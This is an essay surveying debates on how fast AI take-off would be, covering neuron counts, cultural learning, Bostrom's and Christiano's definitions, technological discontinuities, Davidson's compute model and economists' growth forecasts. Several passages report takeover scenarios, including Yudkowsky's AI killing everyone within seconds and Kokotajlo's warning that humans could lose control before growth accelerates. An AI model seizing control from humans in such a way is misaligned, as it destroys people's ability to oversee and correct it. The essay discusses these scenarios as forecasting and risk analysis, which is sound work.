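The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for what is special about the human brain itself. She and a colleague developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. This method gives about 86 billion neurons for a human brain. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

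Her main finding was that the human brain is an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain. It has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected share of them in the cortex, the outer layer that is heavily involved in planning and reasoning. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain is remarkable among primates only for its total number of neurons.

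The total number of neurons in a brain isn't enough to explain intelligence across all animals. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and fewer than 6 billion were in the cortex, where humans have about 16 billion.

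Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence allows a human count of anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, that is 2.2 to 3.5 times as many as chimpanzees have. Nobody has found an organ in the human brain that chimpanzees lack.

Both sides of the 2008 debate can use this result. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that research on human uniqueness pointed to several modest improvements in the brain. He added that important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view. Herculano-Houzel's counts show no such difference. But they also suggest that roughly three times as much of the same material may have been enough to take a species from stone tools to the Moon. AI developers can triple their hardware in far less time than the six million years evolution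 took.

Yudkowsky thought better algorithms accounted for most of the difference. He argued that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, evolution would have got from early hominids to humans much sooner. Counting neurons can't settle this, since two computers with the same number of transistors may run very different programs.

Other apes may have lacked the energy to grow similar brains. Herculano-Houzel proposed that cooking, which makes food easier to digest, gave human ancestors enough energy to support the extra neurons. If so, brain growth depended partly on a skill that people learned from one another.

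### Knowledge that nobody works out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans came to dominate because they accumulate knowledge over generations, and that individuals are not especially good at working out how to survive.

One of his examples is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia. In 1861 they ran short of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless properly prepared. The explorers learned to make their own cakes but missed some of the steps. They ate large amounts and grew weaker every day. Burke and Wills died, but a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

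The explorers had ordinary human brains and a strong reason to think hard, but they lacked a recipe that many generations had refined, possibly without anyone understanding why each step mattered. On Henrich's account, chimpanzees are at a disadvantage mainly because they have to start almost from nothing, and only a small part of the gap between the species comes from what one brain can work out.

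Culture and individual intelligence are hard to separate, though. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. This fits the idea that a species with more to learn from others also evolves to learn better alone. Individual ability also limits what culture can pass on. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees would probably never understand algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another.

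If Henrich is right, the step from ape to human gives much less support to the idea of a lone machine that outthinks the world, and humans may have made a gain that nobody can repeat. Our ancestors went from accumulating almost no knowledge to accumulating a lot. AI systems start with that knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. A somewhat more intelligent machine might then gain far less over us than we gained over apes.

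Yudkowsky stated this objection at length himself. He accepted that humans had crossed some threshold but doubted that they were far past it. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and every child has to learn it again. A machine could copy a complete skill to thousands of others at once. He also noted that printing seemed to bring larger returns than writing had, long after people began to accumulate knowledge, which is a good reason to think better ways of sharing knowledge can still make a large difference. The cultural account therefore shifts some of the worry from a single brilliant machine to a large population of machines that learn from one another.

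### Evolution did not select for engineers

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, challenged the use of this precedent to predict a sudden jump. In *Takeoff Speeds* he argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution barely selected for it, so a few simple changes could make a chimpanzee-like animal much better at inventing things. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements as they go.

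If a breeder selects dogs for their coats for two hundred years and then starts selecting for herding, herding ability may improve dramatically within a few generations. A neighbour who had bred for herding all along would have seen no such jump, and might well have better herding dogs.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report had already argued in the other direction, that what was easy for evolution should be even easier for engineers. Natural selection is slow and can't plan ahead. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the species, and in a population of 500,000 that takes about 875 generations. An engineer can adopt an improvement of that size in an afternoon. This is a good reason to expect faster progress from engineers, but fast progress can still be smooth, so it doesn't answer Christiano's point about jumps.

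A better answer is that AI developers don't select directly for everything that matters either. They trained the early large language models to predict text, and abilities such as translation and simple programming came as by-products. An important ability could appear the same way. Christiano's argument is weaker for abilities that nobody thought to test than for those that developers measure and customers pay for.

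The objection still removes much of the case for a sudden jump. Yudkowsky had never relied much on that case. In 2008 he called the gap between humans and chimpanzees only a "light suggestion" of a threshold, which might not apply to AI that people build. Christiano's argument doesn't refute the simpler point that a fairly small difference between minds can lead to an enormous difference in power, whether or not it appears suddenly.

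### Total for other species, slow for humans

For other species, the result was a complete loss of control. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that humans and their livestock now make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, while wild mammals, from mice to whales, make up the remaining 4%. This part of the precedent should worry people most, because it supports the claim that more capable minds could end humans' dominant position.

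The step from ape to human doesn't support the idea that greater intelligence changes life within months. People with bodies like ours appeared about 300,000 years ago, and they all lived by hunting and gathering until farming began about 12,000 years ago. Our species later came to dominate the planet, but a girl born 100,000 years ago would have lived much as her great-grandmother did.

AI might avoid much of this delay. Yudkowsky contrasted the growth of hominid brains, about fivefold in five million years, with a program that could spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But people had large brains for all of those 300,000 years, so brain growth can't explain most of the wait before farming. They were few, lived in scattered groups, and had to discover almost everything for themselves. AI systems would start with what people have already written down and could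 copy themselves, but Muehlhauser's point about slow experiments would still apply.

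## 2014 to 2023: how abrupt the change would be

If AI systems have to wait for experiments, they can't go from human level to superintelligence instantly, but the transition could still take anywhere from an afternoon to a century. Bostrom divided that range into categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much of the later argument about "fast" and "slow" take-offs started from his definitions.

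### Effort divided by resistance

In Bostrom's scheme, take-off begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult with access to books and computers. It ends when a machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, he called take-off fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A slow take-off would leave time to train experts and negotiate treaties, but in a fast one people could rely only on what they had already prepared.

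He analysed the speed with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation effort ÷ resistance to improvement

Optimisation effort is the amount of skilled design work that goes into the system. At first it comes mostly from human engineers. Bostrom called the point where the system starts doing more of the work than everyone else combined the crossover. From then on, effort grows with the system's intelligence, so if resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the added effort, and the system gains the same amount of intelligence every month. If resistance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be hyperbolic.

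Bostrom's best-known example, which Thorstad criticised, assumes that resistance to improvement falls. Before the crossover, capacity doubles every eighteen months. After the crossover, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the formula reaches infinity at eighteen months. Bostrom offered these numbers only as an illustration.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low resistance near the human level. A single missing idea might hold AI back for years, so that everything else was ready when somebody found it. A machine that understood books as well as a ten-year-old, but read at a computer's speed, could master a national library within weeks. A program that ran on one PC could run on thousands for about a million dollars. Effort would probably increase sharply too, as the first promising project attracted money and engineers. Bostrom admitted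 that nothing outside myth and religion had ever transformed the world in hours, but he still thought a fast or moderate take-off more likely than a slow one.

Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 6* reasonably objected that developers would hardly wait until a machine reached human level to use improvements as easy as the library and the PCs. They were right about the library, since developers trained language models on a large part of the internet years before anyone could claim that the models matched people at most tasks. The hardware argument still holds in another form, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. A company that trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same machines to run many copies.

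The speed of take-off also affects who ends up in charge. Bostrom found that, for six strategic technologies, including nuclear bombs and satellites, the second country to get each one was between one and sixty months behind the first. Suppose an AI project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. A six-month lead would hardly matter if take-off lasted fifty years.

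### A test in annual growth rates

Bostrom's speeds are hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure a machine's general intelligence. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed measuring world output instead. He called a take-off slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

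| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
| 15 years (the fastest so far, ending in 1975) | 4.7% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" take-off includes four years of growth averaging 19% a year. That is about six times the present rate and four times the fastest average rate over any period in which the world economy doubled. Ten years at 19% would multiply output almost sixfold. At 3%, the same increase would take nearly sixty years.

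Christiano expected "merely very powerful" AI to bring economic growth of perhaps 50% a year, some years before stronger systems brought 100%. People would spend those years in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. In a fast take-off, daily life might instead look fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence arrived.

Even a slow take-off might seem sudden to the people living through it. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagined that AI could replace people in any job and that its output tripled every year. The table shows this scenario, with human output fixed at 100.

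| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary human growth would complete the doubling. It then doubles in the fifth year alone. By Christiano's test, this take-off only just counts as slow. An economist in year 1 would see nothing unusual in the growth figures, yet four years later AI would produce three-quarters of total output. If AI still needed people for part of each job, growth would be slower because human labour would be a bottleneck.

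### Speed is not the same as a jump

AI output in this example grows extremely fast but stays on its trend. A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend, and it can happen even when the trend is very slow. People who argue about take-off often confuse speed with discontinuity, so someone who says "no sudden jump" seems to be promising a gentle change.

Christiano's test also partly mixes them, because it compares one doubling with earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same ratio to the whole of economic history and finds two doublings that appear too fast to count as "slow". Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, although it had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. It doubled again by 3000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken less than 4,000 years. Records for that period are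 sparse, but if they are roughly right, the spread of farming was a fast take-off by this ratio, even though growth was too slow for any farmer to notice. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, because growth had already been picking up for centuries.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, also tried to find out how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump. The researchers chose a measure for each, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and calculated how many years early the advance arrived. If progress had been running at two units a year and an invention brought 200 units after five years, it delivered 100 years of progress in five and so arrived 95 years early.

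AI Impacts examined 38 trends. It called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. Because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, that share, about a third, is something like an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of those 12 might meet AI Impacts' standard, which would be 8% of the total.

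*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, several of which happened when a technology crossed a threshold on some other measure. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't fly far. Aeroplanes gained speed and range each year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one had the range to cross non-stop and did so about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Long-range missiles later broke the speed record for a similar reason. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean.

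Two other jumps came from new physics. Chemical explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, but the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. In 1987 scientists found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, although theory had seemed to rule this out much above 30 degrees.

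Sometimes a person or government wanted something odd. The German army wanted the Paris Gun of 1918 to frighten Parisians. It could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. It later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. That cable is also on the list, along with the first cable, an Egyptian pyramid and a New York bridge.

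Whether an event counts as a jump depends on what the researcher measures. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an enormous advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The answer also depends on which curve the researcher fits to past data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that also fits the data. That hyperbola implied infinite ship size by the late 1860s, but on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

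The study found no jump equal to more than ten years of previous progress in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when a neural network called AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress in AI than it looks. The study had only two years of earlier image recognition results to compare with AlexNet. Measuring jumps in years of previous progress also makes them harder to find in a field that moves quickly. If performance had been doubling every year, a thousandfold leap overnight would count as only ten years of progress.

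The list still helps show where a jump in AI might come from. An AI system that can do 90% of a researcher's job still needs a researcher for the rest, much as a fast aeroplane with a short range was no use for crossing the Atlantic. Steady improvement could speed up research only slightly for years, and then greatly once the system could do the whole job alone.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

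Yudkowsky made a similar point when he and Christiano argued over the *Takeoff Speeds* essay in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano's argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and that it would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted the first claim, at least in some sense, but thought the second didn't follow.

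His examples were technologies whose close predecessors had almost none of the same effect. Fermi's reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it first did so. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little new technology but broke the trend in playing strength. He asked where to find the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

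He also mentioned the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were unpowered gliders rather than slower versions of their first successful aeroplane. This example supports both men. Powered flight arrived abruptly, but the first aeroplane was nearly useless, and it took sixteen years of gradual improvement before one crossed the Atlantic nonstop. Christiano had already conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his rule. The historical record suggests that jumps of the kind Yudkowsky describes are real but uncommon.

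The two also disagreed about whether an AI takeoff would show up in world output. Christiano expected growth to climb towards 100% a year, while Yudkowsky expected it to stay near 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much, and pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but approval took far longer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that in his scenario, the takeoff would show up in output only if someone put a dollar value on whatever the AI built after humans were gone.

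Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' search for precedents, made a less extreme version of the same criticism. He argued that humans could lose control of AI before growth accelerated at all, so human standing could end while the economic statistics still looked normal. This is a strong reason not to rely on economic output as a warning sign, even if output is a reasonable way to define slow and fast.

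Christiano wasn't certain of his own view. He thought there was about a 30% chance of a fast take-off by his test, and perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky imagined.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a near-term question they disagreed on, but eventually found one in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, secondary-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six difficult problems. In November 2021, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%.

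In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limits. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better. Both thought the result unlikely, but he gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who previously trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, the same update as seeing a coin land heads once when it was equally likely to be fair or two-headed.

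Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast take-off from about 30% to perhaps 50%. That seems too large a change, because AI could reach every milestone early and still improve smoothly. The result showed that AI mathematics had advanced sooner than he expected, but not that progress had been abrupt. Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier, although they took up to three days on some problems.

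### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate the length of take-off from the inputs to AI development. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its effect on the world. For abilities, he measured the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the mental tasks that people were paid to do in 2020, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. "Readily" means that a business could profitably hand the task over with less than a year's work on software and procedures.

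The model's central assumption is that an AI's abilities depend on the "effective compute" used to train it, according to the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that doubles both its number of chips and the efficiency of its algorithms has four times the effective compute.

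Better AI then increases effective compute in three ways. It earns money, which attracts investment in larger training runs. It speeds up research on chips, which makes computation cheaper. It also speeds up research on algorithms. Each gain allows AI to do more tasks, so it can help more with the next gain.

Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do all the tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. Assuming that AI could do all the tasks by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that crossing this gap would take less than one year, a 50% chance of less than three, and an 80% chance of less than ten. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year.

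Effective compute has to grow about twentyfold each year to cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years. At the same pace, a 100-fold gap would take about a year and a half, and a million-fold gap about four and a half years. The length of the take-off therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody can observe in advance. Davidson's model is useful mainly because it makes people state such assumptions. It also gives a reason to expect a short take-off even without a missing insight or a discontinuity, since the three loops could raise effective compute smoothly across the gap.

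His "three years" is hard to compare with Bostrom's speeds or Christiano's test, because the three men measured between different start and end points.

| | Take-off starts | Take-off ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI matches one ordinary adult | AI vastly exceeds all of humanity combined |
| Christiano | World output begins to double within a few years | World output doubles within one year |
| Davidson | AI can readily do 20% of mental tasks | AI can readily do all of them |

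Much of Davidson's three years would fall before Bostrom's take-off had begun. Christiano's test also depends on how quickly people adopt AI, and adoption can lag far behind capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of work. Part of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but the respondents clearly didn't expect adoption to follow capability immediately.

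### The record to 2026

Christiano was right that AI well short of superintelligence would be useful. By late 2026, hundreds of millions of people used such systems, and companies paid for them to do work such as programming. He had contrasted his view with one in which the world would still look much like it did in 2018 when somebody was about to build a decisive AI, but by late 2026 it had already changed.

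World output had not accelerated as he expected and was still growing by about 3% a year. Yudkowsky also predicted this for the period before the end, but growth would look the same if there were no take-off at all, so it is very weak evidence for his view.

The lack of acceleration does make a fast take-off by Christiano's test more likely if superintelligence is close. A take-off is slow by this test only if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. If a superintelligence appeared in 2029 and doubled output within a year, there would be no time for the slower doubling, so the take-off would count as fast even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly.

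Davidson's three-year estimate can't be checked yet, because there is no agreed figure for the share of mental tasks that AI can readily do. The three years may already have begun. His median date for AI that could do all such tasks was in the early 2040s, but Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates of models of this type had moved to the 2030s. They also warn that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, and that influential models still need independent validation. Language models largely drafted their review for RAND, an American research organisation, and human researchers checked it. In 2026, companies could begin to measure one of Davidson's three loops, in which AI speeds up research on algorithms.

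## 2017 to 2026: would daily life change as fast as the machines?

A better algorithm changes nothing in a kitchen or a hospital until somebody makes something useful with it and other people use it. Economists have tried to estimate how much of a jump in AI capability would reach ordinary life, and how soon. Much of the argument depends on simple arithmetic about slow tasks.

### The slow-task calculation

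Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to firms as well as algorithms. If a product takes 100 days of work and AI does 90 days' worth instantly, the firm still needs the other ten days, so it works only ten times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI does its share 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | If instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
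| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Once AI does its share of the work very quickly, the firm gains far more by giving it another few per cent than by making it faster still. Most of the possible gain therefore comes when people hand over the last few tasks.

Even the tenfold gain assumes that people can change jobs. Say the firm has ten workers, and AI takes over the work of nine while the tenth tests the product. At first, the tester can still test only as many products a month as before, so the firm sells no more. Output rises tenfold only if the other nine learn to test. Extra staff also can't shorten a wait, such as the three years a drug trial may need to find out whether patients relapse.

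### Why the cheap part stops mattering

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the same idea into a model of a whole economy. In the model, production needs many tasks, all essential. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements add less and less to total output, as happened with farming. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that the slowest-improving industries take up a growing share of the economy.

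In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost nothing. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential.

Aghion and colleagues did not rule out an explosion. If machines did every task in making goods, the growth rate would keep rising without limit. If machines also did every task in research, and existing knowledge made new ideas easier to find, growth would be hyperbolic.

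They also considered a superintelligence that arrives before the rest of the economy has changed. If it improved only thinking tasks, its direct effect on the output of goods might be modest, because people or machines would still have to do the physical tasks. It would have to improve those too, and laws of nature limit how far some of them can be improved. Computers calculate about 100 billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and physics limits how much of their heat they can turn into electricity.

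A lot depends on how easily an economy can use more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, people respond to a falling price by buying so much more of the cheap thing that its share of spending rises. If it is below 1, that share falls and the slow parts of the economy limit how fast the whole economy grows. Aghion and colleagues mostly assumed it was below 1.

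In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus examined 89 kinds of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. Products that became relatively cheaper tended to take a smaller share of people's spending, so for consumers the elasticity was below 1. He noted that however much people love their phones, what phones produce can't replace food.

Nordhaus then listed six signs that a singularity was coming from the production side. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, summarises the results:

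- Productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing.
- Wage growth should be speeding up too, and it was also slowing.
- The share of income that goes to owners of capital should approach 100%. It was rising by about 0.5% a year, which would take roughly a century.
- Capital should become very cheap, but outside computing its cost was falling slowly.
- The stock of capital should grow relative to output, and it was shrinking slightly.
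- Information technology should come to dominate that stock, which at the current pace would take more than 100 years.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of his six predictions as failures because the data moved in the opposite direction.

The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when he wrote. They are much weaker evidence about whether one could start, because in models of this type growth can look ordinary in the statistics until machines take over the last essential tasks, and it explodes only then.

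### From almost nothing to 30% a year

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, became the best-known advocate of a small effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would add no more than 0.66% to American productivity over ten years. He wrote in Fortune (2024) that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of the tasks in the economy within a decade, and that businesses gain about 14% on average when they use it. Multiplying the two gives roughly his figure. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate for total output, including the extra investment, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. An increase of that size would add $660 to $960 to an American's annual income of $60,000.

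The multiplication is correct, but the answer is only as reliable as its two inputs, and both describe early tools. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked what would happen if AI could replace people at nearly everything, and defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy would double every two or three years and be nearly fourteen times as large after ten. At the present 3%, it would grow by about a third in ten years.

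His mechanism is the one Alexander suggested, in which AI restarts Kremer's loop between people and ideas by turning money into researchers.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the objections to this argument. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought nobody should be highly confident of it. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical inputs would limit production and how fast companies could automate. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* adds that automating every remote job probably wouldn't be enough for explosive growth, since most jobs also require physical action.

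Acemoglu estimated what tools like those of 2023 would do within ten years, while Davidson estimated what a full replacement for human workers might do within eighty years, so their numbers conflict less than they appear to.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to connect the two with historical data. They calculated that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, about 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people did, so most of the gain came from moving work to rapidly improving machines.

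Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forwards. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". The exact figures therefore deserve little trust, but the long delay before the explosion comes from the slow tasks and doesn't depend on those figures.

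Their critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the timing. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040, but expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30% by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

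In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of software, which is 2% of the American economy, so an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2% richer. The example assumes that software keeps doing the jobs it does today. An AI that drafts contracts or runs a warehouse is also software, but it takes over work in the other 98% of the economy.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, but over about thirty years rather than five. He also warns that weak links delay the benefits but not the dangers. A new medicine needs every step from laboratory to pharmacy to work, whereas someone trying to shut down a bank has to break only one. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) treats the published version of his article as a good case for patience.

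None of these growth rates measures how strange life would become. Coey (2025) points out that total growth can stagnate while AI transforms whole industries and living standards rise enormously. If AI made excellent medical care and teaching almost free, people would spend their money on things that were still scarce, such as houses by the sea. Those things would then dominate the statistics, and measured growth might be slow even if children no longer died of leukaemia.

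### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, which researches the transition to very capable AI, argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimated that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do was growing hundreds of times faster than the human total. At that rate, AI would be doing nearly all the thinking soon after the two totals became about equal.

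MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of the past century packed into a decade. The three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months. Parliaments and courts would still work at their usual speed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about decisions people would have to make in a hurry.

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. By the slow-task calculation, a step that takes 11% of the time now and can't go any faster would prevent it. The best reply is that many slow steps can run at the same time. If AI designs ten times as many promising drugs, hospitals might test them all at once and get ten times as many results in a decade, even if each trial takes as long as it does now. This works only when the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

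Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed case for rapid change in one field, biology and medicine. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in that field within five to ten years of its arrival. He expects it to prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, most cancers and Alzheimer's, and perhaps to double the human lifespan to about 150. He is less confident that AI could bring fast economic growth to poor countries.

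Amodei accepts that intelligence can't simply overcome slow experiments, missing data, human rules or the laws of physics. But he thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that researchers could often have made them much sooner. Scientists found the bacterial DNA sequences now called CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that the system behind them could edit genes. For much of that time nobody had the right idea, and AI might greatly shorten such delays.

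He also argues that trials take so long partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so testing a drug with five times the benefit takes about a twenty-fifth as many people. Doctors could recruit them far sooner, but would still have to wait to see whether they stayed well, and nobody can quickly test whether a treatment lets people live to 150.

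Amodei's forecast is much more persuasive about curing diseases than about extending lifespans. If he is right about either, the human condition changes within a decade, even if daily routines like breakfast and commuting stay the same.

### Forty years to rearrange a factory

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed life substantially, but over decades and with people still in charge. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and people and organisations rearranging their work around those products.

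Factory owners who first bought electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came nearly forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work. Workers and managers also needed new skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people have adopted AI unusually fast. In a survey from August 2024, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week.

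Someone who expects a century of progress in a decade can answer that a capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could at least plan the factory's new layout. An AI that works like a remote employee might not require any reorganisation, since it could use the same email and documents as the person it replaced. New firms could also start without old habits and take customers from existing ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is about reliability. A hospital needs to know how often a system is wrong before letting it choose doses, and it learns this mainly from careful use in real wards. The hospital would still have to check a more intelligent AI. New firms face the same rules and sell to the same customers, who take time to change.

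Their argument is strong where a mistake can kill somebody and a particular person is legally responsible, but weaker where people can use AI without an organisation's permission. A hospital may spend five years approving a diagnostic system while its patients ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

### How much robots could speed up

Many of the slow tasks are physical, so the dispute partly depends on robots. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, describes the most ambitious possibility in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, but if those robots could then mine minerals, drive lorries and run factories, they could build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

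If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years, but if each doubling took four years, the same growth would take forty. The speed of growth depends on how quickly a robot workforce can build more of everything it uses, including mines and power stations as well as robots.

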